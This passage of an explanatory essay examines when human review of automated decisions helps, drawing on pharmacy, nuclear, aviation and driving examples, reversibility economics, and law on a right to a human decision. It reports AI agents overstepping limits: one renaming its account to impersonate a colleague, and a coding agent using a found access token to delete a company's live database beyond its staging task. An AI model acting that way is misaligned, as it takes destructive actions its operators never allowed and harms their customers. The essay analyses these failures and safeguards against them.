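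The average of 0.5% is too low for the afternoon and too high for the other days. It also doesn't show the danger that months of almost perfect performance have left the pharmacist inattentive when the faulty update arrives. One advantage of errors that arrive together is that she may start checking more carefully after she catches a few in a row.

Two systems with nearly the same average accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A system needs less review if its errors are concentrated in recognisable cases than if they could be anywhere.

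An agent's errors can also cluster within a single task, because later steps build on earlier ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. In the paper's analysis of 95 failed runs, the original mistake typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but usually no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate. A person who approved each of the 81 waiting turns separately would find nothing new to object to, but one well-timed check near the start might save the whole task.

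### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

If people can identify the cases where errors are concentrated, the checker can review only those. In the earlier example, children's prescriptions made up 1,000 of the 10,000 but contained 40 of the 50 errors. Suppose the pharmacist's catch rate is 0.3 when she reviews everything but returns to 0.6 when she reviews only the children's prescriptions, where 4% of doses are wrong. She would correct 24 wrong doses instead of 15 and spoil about 19 right doses instead of 199, while doing a tenth of the work. Selective review can therefore raise both the error rate she faces and the share of errors she catches.

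A model's own uncertainty can help decide which cases to send to people, although it becomes less reliable under distribution shift. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was wrong about twice as often on the low-confidence questions sent to people as on questions overall. Showing people the model's two most likely answers to those questions raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right, but there was no clear improvement where it was wrong, which were the cases people were there to correct.

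Selection also changes the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that software uses to hand difficult cases to people. All three passed on a larger share of whichever kind of case was rare in the training data. In the chest X-ray data, the rarer diagnosis made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods could pass on about 10% of all the X-rays, they passed on 38% to 48% of those with the rarer diagnosis.

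In the same study, 226 people then sorted images of galaxies into two types. Those who saw mostly one type were less accurate than those who saw a balanced mix. They made more mistakes on the more common type, the opposite of what the low-prevalence effect would predict. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times, though this explanation comes from exploratory analysis. If it is right, a pharmacist who finds that nearly all of a batch of doubtful prescriptions are correct might start overruling correct doses because she expected more errors.

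Cases not selected for human review still contain some errors, and the selection may miss a whole category of them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only cases that an AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if the AI flagged every error it was assumed able to detect, and 17 if it flagged 60% of them. When people also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the numbers were 27 and 25. These results come from a simulation rather than a trial, but they illustrate how reviewing unflagged cases as well can make up for weaknesses in the selection.

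The pharmacist could likewise check a random sample of 500 of the 9,000 adult prescriptions. At the usual error rate for these prescriptions, there would be about one wrong dose in every two such samples, so the check would do little for patients directly. But if a faulty update raised the error rate to 5%, the sample would contain about 25 wrong doses, and a pharmacist who caught only 30% of them would still find seven or eight.

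## The time available to decide

How well a person can check an automated decision depends on how much time there is compared with how much a competent person needs. A pharmacist can usually spend another minute on a doubtful prescription, but someone taking over from a machine in motion has to finish before the damage happens. Urgency alone is still not a reason to leave a decision to the machine. A crane driver with only seconds to act may be a good safeguard if the right response takes less time than that, while a reactor operator with ten minutes may be a poor one if the task takes longer.

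That person has to do four things:

1. Notice that something has happened.
2. Diagnose what it is.
3. Choose a response.
4. Carry it out.

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), an inspectors' guide from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains why a crane driver needs almost no time to diagnose a fault and choose a response. The driver is already concentrating on the load, the few possible faults are obvious, and the right response is always to stop the crane.

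Suppose software at a chemical works fills tanks with acid. When it fails to stop a pump, an alarm sounds and an operator has to switch off the right pump before the tank overflows. Most people respond quickly and a few take much longer, so it is reasonable to model the response times with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If the median response time is 8 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5, the share of operators who respond within t seconds is Φ(ln(t/8)/0.5), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The last column of the table assumes that 90% of responses are correct, however long they take.

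| Time before the tank overflows | Operators who respond in time | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 8% | 7% |
| 10 seconds | 67% | 61% |
| 30 seconds | Over 99% | 90% |

Six extra seconds make a large difference when an operator has only 4 seconds to respond, but almost none when the operator has 30. The average response time is also a poor guide to how long to allow. In this example the average is about 9 seconds, and about 40% of operators would still not have responded by then.

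### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments that measured the response times of 4,556 participants in partly automated cars. The clock started when the car asked the driver to take over or a hazard appeared, and stopped when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments reported 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45.

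Some experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of what slows drivers down:

| Slower condition | Faster condition | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Visual warning only | Warning by sound | 1.41 seconds |
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | 1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 seconds |
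| First take-over | Second take-over | 1.00 second |
| No request to take over | A request to take over | 0.58 seconds |
| Other traffic | No traffic | 0.49 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | 0.29 seconds |

The differences for visual warnings, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

Holding a phone delays a driver's response much more than looking at a mounted screen does, which suggests that occupied hands are often the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite another of their experiments, in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and understand the warning, and a better alarm can't shorten that movement.

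Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time, and they checked their mirrors or adjusted their position first. The slowest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Because take-over times partly reflect how long drivers choose to take, a long one doesn't prove that a driver couldn't have responded sooner.

A short takeover time doesn't prove that the driver responded well. In several of the studies, drivers with little time reacted quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. Two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite suggest that less than 7 seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds is probably adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe minimum because crashes depend on the slowest responses, and they had only averages. Those averages left out drivers who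 never responded, and only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. The slowest drivers on real roads could therefore be much slower than these averages suggest.

### Stopping or continuing a take-off

In Inagaki's model of an engine-failure alert during take-off, the pilot should have the final say at low speeds and the computer should have it just below V1, the speed beyond which the aircraft can no longer stop safely. The time available explains much of this difference. If the aircraft gains 4 knots every second, an alert 40 knots below V1 leaves the pilot 10 seconds, while an alert 6 knots below V1 leaves her 1.5 seconds. If she needs 2 seconds to begin stopping, she will be too late in the second case, even though her skill is the same in both.

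Two seconds is little time to diagnose an engine failure, because, as Inagaki points out, a fire, a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The message "Engine failure" also requires interpretation, because the right response depends on whether the aircraft has reached V1. He suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead, which would remove that step. In experiments he ran with two colleagues, however, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

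These results come from a mathematical model and laboratory experiments, so they don't establish the exact speed at which the automation in a real airliner should take over the decision from the pilot.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying towards the same point above Überlingen, in southern Germany, at the same height. Both had TCAS, a system that detects likely collisions. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

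An air traffic controller working alone in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided a little over half a minute after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

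The German accident investigators' 2004 report found that the controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given the crews. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, so the crew had noticed that it contradicted the controller. They had to choose which instruction to follow, and the investigators found that the international rules on this were incomplete and partly contradictory.

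In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but they no longer have to decide which instruction to follow.

Inagaki writes that TCAS sometimes gives unnecessary instructions and that pilots may ignore one if they are definitely sure it is wrong. But they are supposed to start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, which is rarely long enough to become sure. A mistaken override is especially dangerous because the other crew is relying on them to follow TCAS. One collision can't show how often controllers give better instructions than TCAS, but there is a strong case for deciding before the alarm sounds which of the two pilots should follow if they conflict.

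### When a hurried check repeats the machine's answer

Hurry can make people accept a machine's mistake as well as override a correct instruction, as the Tupolev's crew did. A pharmacist with five seconds for each prescription can see that a dose is absurdly large, but she can't look up the patient's kidney function. If the software is usually right, it makes sense for her to accept its answer. But then h and f in the gain formula both fall towards zero, and the check achieves little except delay. The hospital may still record that a pharmacist approved every dose, which makes the check look more useful than it is.

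Some indirect evidence suggests that thorough checks need time. In the study of coding agents by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed a silent defect as on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. But strain doesn't always make people rely more on machines. Inagaki cites an experiment in which tired people with several tasks became less likely to switch on automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

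An organisation can test how time pressure affects its staff by giving them cases with known answers at the speed of the real job. If they correct fewer of the machine's errors than they do with more time, and also overturn fewer of its right answers, they are probably deferring to it. If they instead overturn more right answers, hurry is making their own judgment worse.

### The first half hour in a nuclear plant

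Designers of nuclear plants have made the comparison between available and required time a formal criterion. The UK regulator expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that develops quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. The designer has to show that the plant would stay safe if operators did nothing for about the first half hour. Engineers say that operator action is not "credited" during this period, meaning that the safety analysis may not rely on it.

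ONR's 30-minute rule exists because operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, face many alarms, and don't yet understand the situation. ONR says the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would vary with the event and the plant. The 30 minutes start when the plant alerts the operators. A similar rule from an association of European regulators counts from the event itself, which leaves operators less than 30 minutes if the alarm comes late.

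Germany's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), a standard from KTA, the country's nuclear safety standards commission, also required that no protective action by operators be necessary before 30 minutes had passed. It allowed justified exceptions for very rare events. KTA issued a newer edition in 2015.

The American approach allowed shorter times. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), also known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, set the time requirements that a design had to meet before its safety analysis could count on an operator. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, report its figures, in which n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch, that the action requires:

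| How often the event is expected at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total if n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Once in 100 to 1,000,000 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

According to Lee and colleagues, these times come from measurements of operators in simulators and are estimates at the 95% level, so about one response in 20 would be slower. Operators get more time for rarer events, which makes sense because they will have practiced them less. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a later edition of the standard, covers methods for calculating and validating the time needed for manual actions.

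Lee and colleagues, who worked for a Korean engineering company, think that 30 minutes is too cautious for some events. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling system. Korean plants assumed that operators would act after 30 minutes, while the American design they were based on assumed 10. Under the 1994 standard, it would be 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how common the event was thought to be. Assuming a longer delay makes the calculated accident worse, which reduces the calculated safety margin. But the company would benefit from a larger margin, and Lee and colleagues accept that someone would first have to verify that the shorter times suit the Korean plants.

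The criterion still allows operators to act early. ONR says they should be able to start a safety system before it starts automatically, or step in if it fails, but not to switch off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. This arrangement lets operators raise the catch rate in the gain formula while preventing the most dangerous false overrides. Designers of automated processes outside the nuclear industry could use the same arrangement if they know which direction is safe.

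*Item B-17*, a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives a rough idea of how much time pressure might reduce operators' reliability. Its 1982 estimate assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. People would therefore fail 100 times as often as automatic controls at first, but only 10 times as often later. These rates were assumed rather than observed, and the NRC described the uncertainties in its analysis as very large. It closed the issue in 2000 without requiring more automation, because plants had since improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures.

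### Making more time

Designers can often lengthen the time available, so a short window isn't always a reason to remove the person. If the chemical works ran its pump at 40% of normal speed, the operator would have 10 seconds instead of 4, and the chance of responding in time would rise from 8% to 67%. In a nuclear plant, a large enough supply of cooling water gives operators more time by keeping the reactor safe while they work out what is wrong. Operators may also get better information during the extra time.

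An alarm that sounded 6 seconds earlier would help the pump operator as much as the slower pump would. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors with a longer range and cars that warn one another of hazards, rather than new kinds of alert that might save a fraction of a second. But earlier warnings are usually based on weaker evidence, so they may produce more false alarms.

Designers can also reduce the time a person needs. American nuclear plants adopted "symptom-based" emergency procedures, which let operators respond to readings such as pressure and temperature before they have identified the cause. Practice helps too, as the drivers' second take-overs show. Someone should test a design's assumptions about the response with ordinary operators under realistic conditions, which also matters in the case of the 737 MAX pilots.

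Another approach is to share authority in stages. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If she pulls up hard enough, the computer doesn't intervene. If she doesn't respond, it takes control and pulls up. This keeps the benefit of a fast response from the pilot without making safety depend on it, but it works only if the computer's prediction is correct. At the chemical works, an automatic cut-off wouldn't help if it used the same broken level sensor that had failed to stop the pump.

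The machine can also take over part of the action and leave the decision to the person. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a warning that they were about to hit the ground, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes, and the plane crashed. Inagaki argues that the crash could have been avoided if the aircraft had retracted the brakes automatically when the pilots applied full thrust, since nobody would want full thrust and speed brakes at the same time.

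A slower pump also delays every tank, including the thousands that would have filled without trouble, so D rises for all of them. Some processes, such as a missile's approach, can't be slowed at all. Inagaki describes the Aegis defence system on warships, which has a manual mode, a mode in which an operator must press the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave too little time for a person to respond. People can still decide when to switch on the automatic mode and what it may fire at, but they must do so before the attack begins.

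## Reversibility and unequal costs

Extra time before an action is most valuable when nobody can undo the action. How bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether anyone would notice it in time to try are separate questions. The common advice that a machine may make reversible decisions alone but a person should approve irreversible ones treats these as one question, as do some legal rules that grade automated decisions partly by how reversible their effects are.

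An email sent to the wrong colleague can't be unsent, but it may do no harm. Deleting a hospital's patient records could kill people, but staff can restore the records if a full copy exists and the wards' staff notice the loss within minutes. A program that underpays every pension by two pounds a month makes a small, easily fixed mistake, but it could run for ten years because no pensioner checks the sum.

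In the gain formula, Ce has to reflect the cost of a lasting mistake, the cost of undoing it, and the probability that someone notices in time. If these are L, u and q, a mistake costs q·u + (1−q)·L on average. When q is zero, a fully reversible mistake costs as much as an irreversible one.

### What waiting is worth

The standard argument for caution about irreversible acts comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness while people were still learning what it was worth. Because development can't be undone and preservation leaves both choices open, someone who ignores what they may learn later will undervalue preservation. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, worked on the same problem. The gain formula leaves out this value of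 keeping a choice open, known as option value. The OECD calls it quasi-option value and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

One way to wait is to have a human check the action first. Suppose an action gains 10 if it is right, which happens 90% of the time, and loses 100 if it is wrong. A check reduces the payoff by 1 and always reveals whether the action is right.

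| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | | 0 |
| Act at once, with no way to undo a mistake | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
| Check first, and act only if the action is right | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
| Act at once, and undo any mistake for 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |

With the check, an action that otherwise isn't worth taking becomes worth 8. But if people can undo a mistake at a cost of 5, the check saves only 0.5 on average, which is less than its cost of 1, so it is no longer worth doing.

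The last row applies only if somebody always notices the mistake in time. If they notice with probability q, acting at once is worth 9.5q − 1, which beats the check only when q is above about 95%. So an undo button alone isn't enough reason to drop the check.

The checker also has to tell right actions from wrong ones. If she catches a fraction h of the wrong actions and overrides a fraction f of the right ones, checking first is worth 10h − 9f − 2. At the pharmacist's original rates of 0.6 and 0.02, it would be worth 3.8. If the checker approves everything, it is worth −2, which is worse than acting without her, because her time still costs 2.

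A rushed approval step is most likely to fail the condition that waiting brings new information. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's original case, information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. A doctor who waits until Monday for a blood test also learns something by waiting, but an approver who has the same information as the software, with nobody to call and nothing to look up, usually doesn't. Sometimes the only way to learn is to act, and then a small trial is better than waiting.

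The economic result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When the choice is how much to do, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for holding back applies more often than economists had thought, but can fail when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later.

### Does an irreversible decision need a person?

The claim is right about cases like a large bank transfer to a new account. The bank can hold the money for a day, which is a safe default, meaning that nothing bad happens if the clerk does nothing or asks for more time. The clerk can then phone the customer, who has information the software lacks, and use it to tell which transfers should go through and which should be stopped.

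Without a safe default, the claim can fail even if the checker is perfect. Suppose the action is closing a gas main after a sensor reports a leak, with the same gains and losses as before. If the leak is real, the gas does 20 worth of damage during the minute a check takes. Checking first is now worth 0.9 × (10 − 20) − 1, or −10, while closing the main at once is worth −1. The damage from waiting can't be undone either. The OECD similarly notes that money invested in a fishing fleet that nobody can convert to another use is as unrecoverable as some environmental losses. When both choices have irreversible effects, irreversibility alone doesn't favour waiting.

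The claim also fails when the person's mistake is the irreversible one. Suppose archive software keeps too many files, and a records manager can override it and destroy them. She can delete a wrongly kept file next year, but she can't recover one she wrongly destroys, so she adds a kind of error that the system didn't have before.

Press reports in October 2026 said an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a Swedish reality series weeks before broadcast. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, denied this. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that TV4's programme director blamed human factors and a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the makers could edit the season again, but the broadcast was delayed until 2027. If TV4's account is right, requiring human involvement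 would not have prevented the loss, but a working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an AI agent erased it.

### Stopping and starting

Giving someone the power to stop an action is much safer than giving them the power to start one. A clerk who can only hold transfers loses 10 when she holds a good one. If she can also release transfers that the software has blocked, she loses 100 when she releases a bad one. She should therefore hold a transfer whenever the chance that it is bad is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, but release a blocked one only if she is more than 91% sure that it is good.

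A vague suspicion can therefore justify stopping a process, while starting one takes strong evidence. This is a good reason to let junior or hurried staff stop a process even if they couldn't be relied on to take it over. But it assumes that stopping is safe. In a nuclear emergency, the cautious choice is to start the safety system, and stopping it is dangerous. The important distinction is therefore between powers that only let a person make the process safer and powers that also let them make it more dangerous.

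Requiring a person and a machine to agree before acting is another way to limit the power to start an action. If each would wrongly demolish a sound building 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, requiring both to agree lowers the rate to 0.01%, while letting either order a demolition alone raises it to about 2%. But requiring agreement also makes failures to act more common. If each would miss a real fire 1% of the time, again for unrelated reasons, an alarm that needs both will miss about 2% of fires, and one that either can set off will miss 0.01%.

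The power to stop a system is useful only while the system is still acting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of its coding tool let it run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5%. Interrupting instead of approving is a reasonable way to supervise a long series of small edits, because a user who spots a mistake can go back to an earlier version. It gives no protection against a single command that finishes before anyone has read it.

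### Other ways to buy time

An automatic delay requires no judgment when the action is taken. For example, software can mark a file as deleted, hide it, and destroy it two days later. The delay helps only if someone notices the loss in that time, and it can do harm when data needs to be deleted promptly, as with leaked personal data.

Staged roll-out suits cases where people learn by acting. Suppose the action in the table is a new pricing rule for 100 shops, and each shop contributes a hundredth of the gain or loss. If the rule is wrong, trying it in one shop first loses 1. If that trial shows whether the rule is right and the delay causes no loss, the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1, or 8.9, which is better than the human check. Staged roll-out requires harm that comes in small pieces and shows up quickly, so it doesn't work for actions like a demolition.

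Software can also save a copy before each risky step. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents, takes a snapshot before any file deletion, overwrite or database change. It reserves human approval for actions with irreversible effects outside the system, such as sending emails, which a snapshot can't undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent's working context, from which developers can always remove an email, and the recipient's memory, from which they can't.

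Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. They also tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but erased the colleague's work every time. A method that merged the versions kept that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. A person helps in that case because deciding which sentence the file should contain requires knowing the file's purpose.

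A second automated system can check the first. In Anthropic's comparison of such a check with paid testers, the automated check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers had nothing of their own at risk, and the figures don't measure how often either wrongly blocked safe commands. Still, these limits are unlikely to explain why the testers added so little. Anthropic continues to recommend that users review the tool's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That fits its data only if people review more carefully when they know the stakes. Users reject 39% of the plans the tool presents but 3% of its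 individual requests, which hints that they might, although they may have simply disliked some of those plans.

Asking people to approve only irreversible actions could reduce the fatigue. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system that lets people work alongside AI agents, does roughly this. Its developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user must approve the "always" cases, such as uploading a file, and an AI model decides whether the "maybe" cases, such as clicking a button, need approval.

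The number of prompts this saves depends on which actions require approval. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of almost a million agent actions were irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would mean one prompt per 125 actions. Its model Claude made those classifications without seeing each customer's whole system. Waghmare and Sufi applied a stricter policy to recordings of agents doing harmless test tasks. It required approval for anything that took more than a simple restoration to undo, and for some actions that might leak data. This would have meant 1,904 prompts in 8,761 actions, or about 22%, slightly more than under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. They also found that it is hard to label how reversible an action is. When Sufi reviewed 148 of their draft labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he rated 67 of the actions harder to undo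 than the draft had.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and customer records for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent had been working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it hit a problem with login credentials. It found an access token and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect a car.

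Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the deletion. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. The same command made the backups look unavailable, though Railway later recovered the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and also delayed the deletion of backups.

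The error was severe, and people noticed it quickly because bookings had vanished. PocketOS apparently couldn't undo it, but its host could. Waghmare and Sufi's condition about authority addresses this difference.

A prompt asking for approval might have prevented the deletion, but I wouldn't count on it. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and a user who believed the agent was working on a test copy could easily have approved it. A prompt stating that the volume held a live customer database would have been far better. A token that worked only in the staging environment, which Railway offered, would have blocked the command without asking anyone. The 48-hour delay would have prevented permanent loss, but the rental desks would still have been without their records until someone reversed the deletion.

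A deletion can be undone only if someone notices it in time. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes another 2026 case, in which Claude deleted a year of lecture notes while updating page numbers. Claude left a message saying so, and the professor recovered the files from Dropbox. If the PocketOS agent had silently deleted an archive that the company opens once a year, the 48-hour delay would have ended before anyone noticed. For data like that, a company needs either a much longer delay or prior approval from someone who knows what the archive is for.

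## Decisions that turn on values

If a company agrees on what an archive is for, someone who knows that purpose can judge whether software should delete the archive. In other decisions, people disagree about the right answer even when they know all the relevant facts.

Suppose a council's software gives each of 1,000 empty flats to the applicant who has waited longest. Nobody disputes 900 of these choices. In the other 100 cases, a family with children is second in line, and a housing officer gives 40 of those flats to the family instead.

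| | If the longest wait should win | If children should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Flats the software gives to the wrong applicant | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong choices the officer corrects | 0 | 40 |
| Right choices the officer overturns | 40 | 0 |

If waiting time should determine priority, the officer has no errors to catch and a false override rate of 4%. If children should come first, she catches 40% of the errors and makes none of her own. More time or training wouldn't show which column is right, so an auditor has to choose one before measuring anything. Novelty, time pressure and error frequency affect how often people catch errors, but a dispute about values makes it unclear what counts as an error.

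### Three meanings of "value-laden"

People call a decision value-laden for at least three reasons, and only one of them predicts that a human check will improve results on a measure everyone accepts.

Sometimes the machine's objective leaves out something that everyone involved cares about. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, gives the example of an institution that replaces need with predicted cost. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported a real case in *Science*, in which software used in American hospitals chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underrated how ill the Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

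Nobody thought high bills made a patient deserve extra care. A doctor who noticed a very ill patient with low bills could therefore improve the result by the hospital's own standard. But a programmer who made the software predict illness instead of bills would help all such patients, including those no doctor noticed.

In other cases, people agree on the facts but not on the trade-off. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) point out that there can be a correct answer to whether someone is guilty, but not necessarily to how long the sentence should be. Software can predict whether the offender will commit another crime, but that prediction doesn't determine how much the risk should count toward the sentence.

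Bail decisions involve a similar trade-off. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give the highest risk of misconduct at which a judge should release a defendant:

Highest acceptable risk = cost of a wrongful detention ÷ (cost of a wrongful detention + cost of a wrongful release)

If a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention, the risk limit for release is 20%. If it is nine times as bad, the limit is 10%. A defendant with a 15% risk would be released under the first weighting and detained under the second, even if the judges applying them accepted the same prediction. Putting a judge in charge of the software would replace its weighting with the judge's, which only people who prefer the judge's weighting would consider an improvement.

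The affected person may also have a claim to be judged by someone who can answer for the decision. A nurse accused of misconduct may want a manager to hear her account, explain the decision, and face her union if the explanation is poor. Her claim doesn't predict better outcomes, but meeting it requires the manager to do these things, so signing a list of dismissals without hearing anyone is not enough.

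### The right to a human decision

Some lawyers want to give people a legal right to a human decision, and European data-protection law already contains a version of one. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tests four possible justifications for it:

1. People decide more accurately.
2. Those affected have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons.
3. Machines don't reason properly or treat people as individuals.
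4. Automated decisions have harmful effects on society, such as giving the state too much power.

He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. On accuracy, he cites Flint, Michigan, which in 2018, under pressure from residents, gave up an effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who replaced it found defective pipes far less often. On reasons, he notes that officials often give no reasons for their decisions, for example when police stop someone in the street.

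Huq also doubts that human decisions are always more dignified. A benefits claimant may find it humiliating to have a hurried official examine her failings, and may prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, a sympathetic review of Huq's article in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese adds that customers who use eBay's automated dispute system are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. This is weak evidence about government decisions, since losing a benefit is much more serious than a dispute over an online purchase.

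Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one based on sound data that also respects due process, privacy and equality. But he makes an exception for decisions with ethical or normative components, which he thinks machines are not suited to make. He says many of the questions courts settle have such components.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgement on the ground of individual justice, the assessment of each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. For example, two college applicants might have the same exam mark, though one took the exam in her second language. A programmer could add first language to the model, but any two applicants who matched on every recorded fact would still get the same answer. Binns concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice. Sabera, in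 *Beyond “Fairness”*, similarly argues that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe the right to be treated as an individual, and that making them more accurate or fairer would not solve this.

Huq considers a related argument about evidence. Suppose his laptop screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who looks at it has evidence that would have been different if the screen had been another colour, but Huq, who is out and guessing from the nine-tenths figure, does not. The argument is that group statistics are like that figure. A person's own conduct doesn't change them, so punishing people based on them does little to deter. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's, and that governments mostly use these tools to predict what people will do, not to establish what they did. His reply is weaker against Sabera's objection, which concerns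 what a defendant is owed, whether or not anyone is deterred.

Binns acknowledges two difficulties for his own position: individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and some people may get more human judgement than others. In a 2020 talk, *Human judgements in AI loops*, Binns asked how to avoid giving human discretion to the privileged while leaving the powerless with automated decisions. That could easily happen if people had to appeal to reach a human and only some could afford a lawyer.

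Solove and Matsumi are more pessimistic about machines than Huq is. They argue that algorithms shift attention towards whatever is easy to count, and that machines can't make moral judgements. A college may need such judgements when it wants to treat applicants consistently but also make exceptions for unusual talent and admit a varied class. They say good decisions ultimately depend on good humans, but they don't conclude that adding a person solves the problem. In their view, people often perform badly when reviewing an algorithm's output, and nobody yet has a good blueprint for combining people and algorithms.

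*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) considers purposes for this European right, ranging from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has failed at all of them. It recommends looking beyond humans in the loop to other legal ways of fostering human agency.

### The same case before different judges

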